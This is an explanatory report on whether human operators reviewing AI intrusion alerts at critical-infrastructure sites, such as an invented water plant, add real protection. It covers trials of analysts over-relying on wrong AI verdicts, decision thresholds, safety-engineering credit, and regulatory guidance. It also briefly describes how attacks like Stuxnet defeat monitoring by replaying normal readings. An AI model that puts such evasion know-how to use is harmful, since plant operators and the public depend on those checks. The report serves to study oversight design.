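Bono's trial is the most informative of three recent studies of people reviewing security alerts with AI. He works for Microsoft, which makes the product he tested, an AI agent that sorts suspicious emails reported by staff. The trial randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails. The first group, of 52, worked without AI. The second, of 56, saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. The third, of 59, saw the emails in the same order as the second but did not know that an AI was involved.

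Analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute with the agent. Bono calculated that figure from the analysts' answers, assuming that the agent made no mistakes and that nobody reviewed the emails it called harmless. About 83% of the gain came from the shorter queue, and 17% from seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations. No group saw verdicts without explanations, so the trial cannot show what the explanations contributed.

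The agent had judged every email in the original sample correctly, so Bono created wrong verdicts and gave each analyst one of each kind. The table shows how often analysts reached the same verdict as the agent:

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it | Analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right, "malicious" | 88% | 82% |
| Wrong, "malicious" | 54% | 48% |
| Right, "not malicious" | 86% | 65% |
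| Wrong, "not malicious" | 46% | 17% |

More than half the analysts accepted a wrong "malicious" verdict, but almost as many in the comparison group made the same mistake without AI, and the difference could be due to chance. A wrong "not malicious" verdict had a much larger effect, raising the share who missed a real attack by 29 percentage points.

For emails that the agent called harmless, these percentages give a *d′* of 1.18 with the agent and 1.34 without it, and a *c* of 0.49 with the agent and −0.28 without it. So the agent barely changed how well analysts told the emails apart, but made them much more willing to accept "harmless". The calculation is rough because it uses group averages.

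Bono concludes that having people review emails the agent has cleared brings little benefit, since reviewers mostly agree with the agent. But without review, every wrong "not malicious" verdict gets through, compared with 46% when people check them. Skipping review may still be reasonable for phishing emails, but the trial provides no evidence that it would be reasonable at a water plant.

For its benchmark, the Cloud Security Alliance randomly assigned 148 people with SOC or incident response experience to investigate two cloud-security alerts, with or without an assistant from the vendor Dropzone AI. People with the assistant finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. The Alliance reports that they were right 97% and 85% of the time, compared with 68% and 63% for those without it. Virtualization Review gives the unaided figures as 86% and 81%, which would make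 the accuracy benefit much smaller. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) says in a press release that Dropzone supported the project but did not influence its content.

The Alliance also reports that the completeness of investigations fell from the first alert to the second, by 29% without the assistant and by 16% with it, and attributes this to fatigue. But the second alert was a different problem and may have been harder to investigate fully. A more serious gap is that the Alliance describes no case in which the assistant was wrong. The benchmark therefore shows how people perform with a helpful assistant but cannot detect over-reliance.

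*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) included misleading recommendations in a simulated security operations centre. People who saw a misleading recommendation early tended to stay sceptical and overrule the AI even after it improved. Those who first saw several correct recommendations often began accepting them almost automatically. Confident wording also made people more likely to accept a recommendation.

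The paper doesn't give the number of participants or any statistical tests, and not all the participants were SOC analysts. It also states that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, which is hard to reconcile with comparing people by whether they met an early mistake. The findings are a good reason to vary the order of alerts in a seeded test, but they don't establish the size of the effect. None of the three studies tested plant operators or let participants check physical equipment, such as a tank.

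### Whether a person plus a detector beats the detector alone

Trained operators could outperform untrained ones and still do worse than the AI would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. For decisions between fixed options, such as "attack" or "not an attack", the shortfall was 0.27.

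The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. For example, the AI was 73% accurate in each of two tasks with the same design. People recognised 81% of birds alone and 90% with AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, which was still below the AI's 73%.

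Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the same pattern for generative AI in a newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis*. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people improved by 0.53 with AI. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people working with AI scored 0.35 below the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Results varied widely between experiments. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small human audits. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis but were associated with larger gains for people in the 2026 one.

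The reliance rates show how a person can make a good AI worse. Write *w* for the share of AI verdicts that are wrong, *o* for the over-reliance rate and *u* for the under-reliance rate. The change in accuracy from adding the person is

*w*(1 − *o*) − (1 − *w*)*u*.

The first term counts the AI's mistakes that the person corrects, and the second counts the right verdicts that the person wrongly rejects. After practice, the operators in the earlier table have both rates at 20%. If the AI is wrong half the time, they raise accuracy from 50% to 80%. If it is wrong one time in ten, they lower accuracy from 90% to 80%. To avoid lowering accuracy in that case, they would have to reject fewer than 9% of the AI's right verdicts.

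At the invented plant, where nearly all alerts are false, acting on every alert would mean calling out an engineer about 1,000 times in 100 days. The same operators would cut this to about 200, and accuracy would rise greatly. But they would dismiss one real alert in five, so the share of attack windows that lead to action would fall from 95% to 76%. People who only review alerts can never catch more attacks than the detector. A utility therefore has to weigh needless call-outs against missed attacks, which it can't do from a single accuracy figure.

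The best argument for keeping people in the process is that they know things the detector doesn't. In SOC fieldwork described in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), analysts gathered evidence from several systems, but the final decision still depended on local knowledge. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why this matters. The less a person's information overlaps with the AI's, the more they gain from combining the two, and someone who combined them perfectly would never do worse with AI than without it. A person spotting fake reviews reads the same text as the AI, whereas an operator can get information the detector lacks, for example by phoning the contractor.

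The Berlin students opened the right readings and still accepted a wrong diagnosis, so having the information is not enough. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove that a human and an AI together can outperform both the human alone and the AI alone only if they correct each other's mistakes. In seven clinical case studies, they also found that a strong AI can discourage people from making corrections. A better detector could therefore make operators less likely to use what they know.

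A test seeded with wrong AI verdicts can directly measure how well operators check. Some of the errors should be detectable only through a work order, a phone call or the float gauge. The tester then counts how often operators look for that evidence and change the verdict because of it, and scores the AI alone on the same alerts.

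## Limits for safety-critical decisions

Operators who do well in a test will still misjudge some alerts on shift, so a plant has to limit the damage a wrong decision can do. It can restrict the actions it allows after a review and use equipment that works whatever the operator decides.

### Sorting actions by consequence and reversibility

At the invented water plant, an operator who has finished a review might choose among these actions:

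| Action | Cost if the alert is false | How to undo it | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the alert | A few minutes | Nothing to undo | Operator |
| Call an engineer or the SOC | A broken night's sleep | Nothing to undo | Operator |
| Isolate a remote connection | The vendor or SOC loses access | Reconnect within minutes | Operator, for connections on an approved list |
| Switch to manual control | Someone has to watch the tank continuously | Return to automatic once an engineer has checked the controller | Operator, who informs the supervisor at once |
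| Shut down the supply | The town loses water and the pipes lose pressure | Hours of refilling, flushing and testing | Manager, unless people are in immediate danger |

An action that operators can reverse within minutes needs less evidence than one that takes a day to undo, because they can quickly correct a mistake if later checks reveal it. At a water utility, for example, an operator could isolate a vendor's connection while a technician is still walking to the float gauge, but should normally have the gauge reading before anyone shuts off the town's water. Only logging the alert does the least harm if the alert is false but the most if it is real, because the intruder keeps access.

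The order will differ between sites. A connection that only the vendor uses is easy to give up, but at an unstaffed pumping station the same line may carry the operator's own commands. Stopping a standby pump disrupts almost nothing.

Manual control is an option only if staff can still run the process by hand. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), Robert M. Lee, the head of the industrial security company, urges organisations to ask how they would run without the AI systems they are adopting. If operators have never run the tank by hand, a plant should not count on them to do it during an attack.

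### A threshold for acting

Decision theory offers a rule for how much evidence an action needs. Write *p* for the probability of an attack after the checks, C_false for the cost of acting when there is no attack, and C_miss for the loss that acting would prevent if there is one. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × C_false on average, and not acting costs *p* × C_miss. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

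*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Suppose that switching to manual control and calling in extra staff in response to a false alarm costs $50,000, and that an attack nobody stops costs $2,000,000. The threshold for responding is then an attack probability of 50,000 / 2,050,000, or about 2.4%.

For the alert at 02:14, the probability of an attack was 0.1% at first and 1.9% after the operator found the unscheduled change, both below the threshold for acting. The gauge reading raised it to 49%, far above the threshold. In the version where a technician might have entered the wrong scale for a new sensor, the probability was 13%. An operator who acted at 13% would be wrong about seven times in eight, but acting would still lead to lower expected losses than not acting.

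C_miss should include only the loss that the action would prevent. If the intruder has already reprogrammed the controller and isolating the connection would prevent only half the damage, C_miss falls to $1,000,000 and the threshold rises to 4.8%. The rule also leaves out the option of checking further. At a probability of 1.9%, a six-minute walk to the tank was better than either acting or closing the alert.

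Another weakness is that the rule treats each alert separately. Under the rule, a $300 call to an engineer is justified if the chance of a real intrusion is above 0.015%. A bare alert has a 0.1% chance of being real, so the rule favours calling about all ten alerts a day. After a week of this the engineer would probably stop answering promptly, so each needless call really costs more than $300.

### When the costs are injuries or guesses

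Shutting off a town's water could leave a hospital without a supply or firefighters without pressure. To apply the rule to a shutdown, someone has to put a price on an injury and estimate how often a needless shutdown causes one. At $10 million per injury and one injury per 200 needless shutdowns, C_false rises from $50,000 to $100,000 and the threshold from 2.4% to 4.8%. At one injury per 20, the threshold is 22%. A plant that has never had such a shutdown has no data for choosing between these estimates.

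Even with better data, the formula would still treat danger to a few patients as equivalent to a large enough repair bill, and an operator should not have to make that trade-off alone at night. The formula also leaves out any injury that the action might cause during a real attack.

Even purely financial costs are often guesses. Suppose managers can say only that a needless action would cost between $20,000 and $200,000, and a missed attack between $500,000 and $20 million. The threshold could then be anywhere between 0.1% and 29%. At a 13% probability of attack, operators following the rule would act under some of these estimates and wait under others.

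The formula is still useful for planning, since it shows that actions that cause little disruption and can be reversed do not require certainty. For actions that could injure people, engineers should look in advance for a safer alternative, such as stopping the pump instead of the town's supply. If there is none, the plant should settle beforehand who decides and what evidence that person needs.

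### What better questions cannot fix

The review routine begins with an alert, so it cannot detect attacks that raise none, such as one that falsifies the level and inflow readings so that they match. Lee writes that too many organisations either do not monitor their OT networks or rely on office-network monitoring, mistakenly believing that it covers OT.

An attacker can also feed the same false data to the detector and the operator. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant by changing their speed while replaying recorded normal readings to the monitoring systems. An operator who checked the screens for more evidence would have seen only normal readings, and a detector that received the same recordings would have found no mismatch. Exposing such an attack requires an independent check, which some equipment does not allow. For example,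 a sealed vessel may have a single temperature sensor and nothing a technician can safely touch or look into.

Some attacks cause damage within seconds. If an intruder suddenly closes a valve on a long water main, the pressure wave can burst a pipe before anyone reads the alert. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

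Real attacks are also too rare to give operators practice. If five operators shared the alerts at the invented plant, each would see a real attack about every 17 months, with more than 1,000 false alerts in between. Many actual plants are attacked far less often. Drills provide some practice, but only with attacks that a trainer has thought of.

### How safety engineers credit an operator's response

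Functional safety engineers design the protective functions that act when a process goes wrong. They had to estimate the value of an operator's response long before plants used AI. Their usual measure is the risk reduction factor:

risk reduction = 1 / probability of failure on demand.

A demand is an occasion when the protection has to work. If operators fail to respond correctly to one alarm in ten, their responses reduce the frequency of overflows by a factor of ten, so an overflow that would otherwise happen every 10 years happens every 100 years.

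In its guidance on IEC 61511, the safety standard for process industries, IEC (2003) allows a plant to claim a risk reduction of up to ten for an operator's response to an alarm without designing the alarm system to the standard. The main conditions are:

- A document describes the response that the alarm requires.
- The operator has enough time to respond.
- The plant can give assurance that the operator will be trained in the response.
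- The alarm does not use a control sensor whose failure could itself create the danger.
- The alarm does not share a sensor with the automatic safety system that it supports.

A plant can claim at most a tenfold risk reduction in this way, and the guidance says the credit should also reflect how quickly the operator must act and how complex the task is. For a larger claim, the whole chain must meet the standard, including the sensor, the alarm display, the human response and the equipment the operator uses to end the danger. EEMUA's *Safety Related Alarm* expresses the same limit as a probability, requiring the complete function, including the operator, to fail less than one time in ten on average. A newer edition of the IEC guidance appeared in 2016, so engineers should take the exact conditions from that edition.

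An AI intrusion alert fits these conditions poorly. It has no definite response until someone has diagnosed the cause. The invented detector also reads the same level sensor that controls the pump, and a false reading from that sensor causes the overflow.

The risk reduction is also too small. Even with practised operators, the invented plant would fail to act on 24% of attack windows, which gives a risk reduction factor of about four. To reach ten, operators could dismiss no more than about 5% of real alerts, and showing that rate would take a test of roughly 60 attacks in a row without a miss. It seems safest to give the alert no credit in the plant's safety calculations and to treat it as an extra warning.

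### What automatic protection adds

Kenexis' *SIS Engineering Handbook* (2018) describes engineered safeguards as devices that detect an out-of-control situation and move the process to a safe state. Its examples include emergency isolation valves, pressure relief and safety instrumented systems (SIS), which combine sensors, logic and actuators. At the water plant, the simplest such safeguard would be a float switch that cuts the pump's power at 4.2 metres. The switch does not use the falsified reading, and nobody has to decide whether there is an intruder.

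Engineers rate automatic safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). SIL 1 corresponds to a risk reduction of 10 to 100, SIL 2 to 100 to 1,000, and SIL 3 to 1,000 to 10,000. Suppose the tank's level sensor jams at a low reading once every ten years:

| Protection | Fails on demand | Overflow about once in |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always | 10 years |
| Alarm and operator, with the maximum credit | 1 time in 10 | 100 years |
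| Automatic switch | 1 time in 100 | 1,000 years |
| Both, if they fail independently | 1 time in 1,000 | 10,000 years |

The last row is valid only if nothing can disable both protections at once. At Buncefield, the level sensor and the separate switch both failed. The ratings also concern equipment faults, not deliberate attacks. An intruder can wait until the protection is out of service, or reprogram a safety controller that is reachable over the network. A float switch with no network connection therefore protects against an intruder better than its rating suggests.

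Automatic protection sometimes stops equipment when nothing is wrong, and it covers only the dangers that engineers foresaw. The float switch prevents an overflow even if the operator makes the wrong decision at 02:44, but it does nothing if the intruder empties the tank or changes the chlorine dose. Operators still need to review alerts for these cases and find out why the switch operated.

### The agencies' advice and NIST's plans

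The December 2025 guidance is firmest about language models. The agencies warn that AI can produce plausible but false information, and write that systems such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The guidance does not define a safety decision. Deciding whether to stop a pump before a tank overflows is clearly a safety decision. Writing a paragraph about an alert is not, but if an operator closes the alert only because the paragraph attributes it to a stuck sensor, the model has in effect made the decision.

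The agencies' advice applies directly to the design by Woo and colleagues, in which a language model gives the verdict in unclear cases. A plant that relied on that verdict to decide to leave a pump running would go against the advice.

The agencies also state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual operation. They want plants to know the ratio of false positives to real detections, which is about 1,050 to one for the invented detector.

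The agencies recommend that operators ask for documentation of the AI's decisions, but they call it "an open question" whether explainability tools, which mainly help developers understand a model, would be adequate for OT. The attribution tests by Fung and colleagues support this doubt, since even the best detector usually ranked the wrong part first.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing more specific American guidance. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, announce a profile on trustworthy AI that will apply NIST's general AI risk management framework to critical infrastructure. They want it to address deterministic behaviour, explainability, fail-safe operation and "graceful degradation", in which a failing system loses functions gradually instead of all at once. They also emphasise rigorous testing and resistance to manipulated inputs.

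Their examples include AI agents that respond to cybersecurity incidents autonomously within tested guardrails. That appears to leave less room for human approval than the agencies' advice does, although blocking a stolen office account is very different from stopping pumps. The April 2026 note contains no requirements. It includes a request for infrastructure operators to submit use cases and identify gaps in existing guidance, so a utility could still ask what a night operator can realistically check.

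### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Under *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions and remain aware of automation bias. According to the text on activeMind.legal, they must also be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system in a safe state. These abilities are sensible, but none involves evidence from outside the system, so an operator could have all of them and still be unable to tell whether a tank is full.

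Most intrusion detectors probably fall outside these rules, because the recital quoted by Mishcon de Reya does not count purely cybersecurity components as "safety components". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of where the boundary lies. A law firm's summary, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), lists these among them:

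| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to monitor critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown procedures | Monitoring the cybersecurity of energy grid networks |
| An AI pressure sensor in a system that monitors water pressure | Predictive maintenance of gas pipelines where existing safety systems keep working independently |

The water plant's detector is hard to classify because it scores both network messages and tank levels. The cybersecurity exclusion probably applies if the vendor sells it only to find intruders, but it may be a safety component if the vendor also sells it to prevent overflows. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, defines a safety function as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It also counts AI systems as safety components if their failure would endanger health and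 safety, so a detector labelled as a cybersecurity product might still be one.

The draft guidelines would also limit the rules for critical infrastructure to systems used by organisations that the authorities have designated as "critical entities" under a separate directive. The same detector could therefore be classed as high-risk at a large regional supplier but be unregulated at a small water works, where the operator is likely to have the least help.

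The amendments postponed the main dates. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists 2 December 2027 for the high-risk category that includes critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. McCann FitzGerald says that infrastructure systems already in use before December 2027 stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030. A publicly owned water utility should check whether it counts as a public authority for this purpose.

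The amendments weakened the training duty in Article 4. Organisations must still take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

### Whether human approval protects the plant

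The agencies see keeping people in the loop as a safeguard because operators supply context, help catch the AI's errors, and stay trained for emergencies by doing the work. If a detector could shut down pumps by itself, an intruder could cut off the town's supply just by making traffic look like an attack. Having to convince a person makes this harder. A person, unlike software, can also answer for the decision afterwards.

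Critics think that human approval often reassures an organisation without making anything safer. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one says, "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." At worst, approval shifts the blame to someone who had no way to check the alert. An operator might have two minutes to decide, only the detector's explanation to go on, and nobody to send to the tank. If the operator clicks "approve" and the town loses its water, the log shows the operator's name, although the vendor designed the screen, an engineer set the threshold, and a manager decided that one person could cover the night.

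The wording of the AI Act partly supports this objection. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. Awareness is also a weak remedy, since most of the Berlin students accepted a wrong diagnosis despite a warning.

Neither position is right about every kind of review, because the value of a review depends largely on whether the reviewer can find out whether a verdict is correct. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts stopped about half of the wrong "not malicious" verdicts. That helps, but it isn't reliable enough to protect a town's water.

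A plant can judge its approval step by whether the operator has enough time, a source of evidence outside the detector's data, and permission to refuse without being punished for a false alarm. A record of 500 approvals and no refusals does not show whether anyone would stop a bad recommendation, so the plant should include bad recommendations in its seeded tests. If operators cannot check a certain kind of action, managers should decide in advance whether it happens automatically or not at all, and sign that decision.
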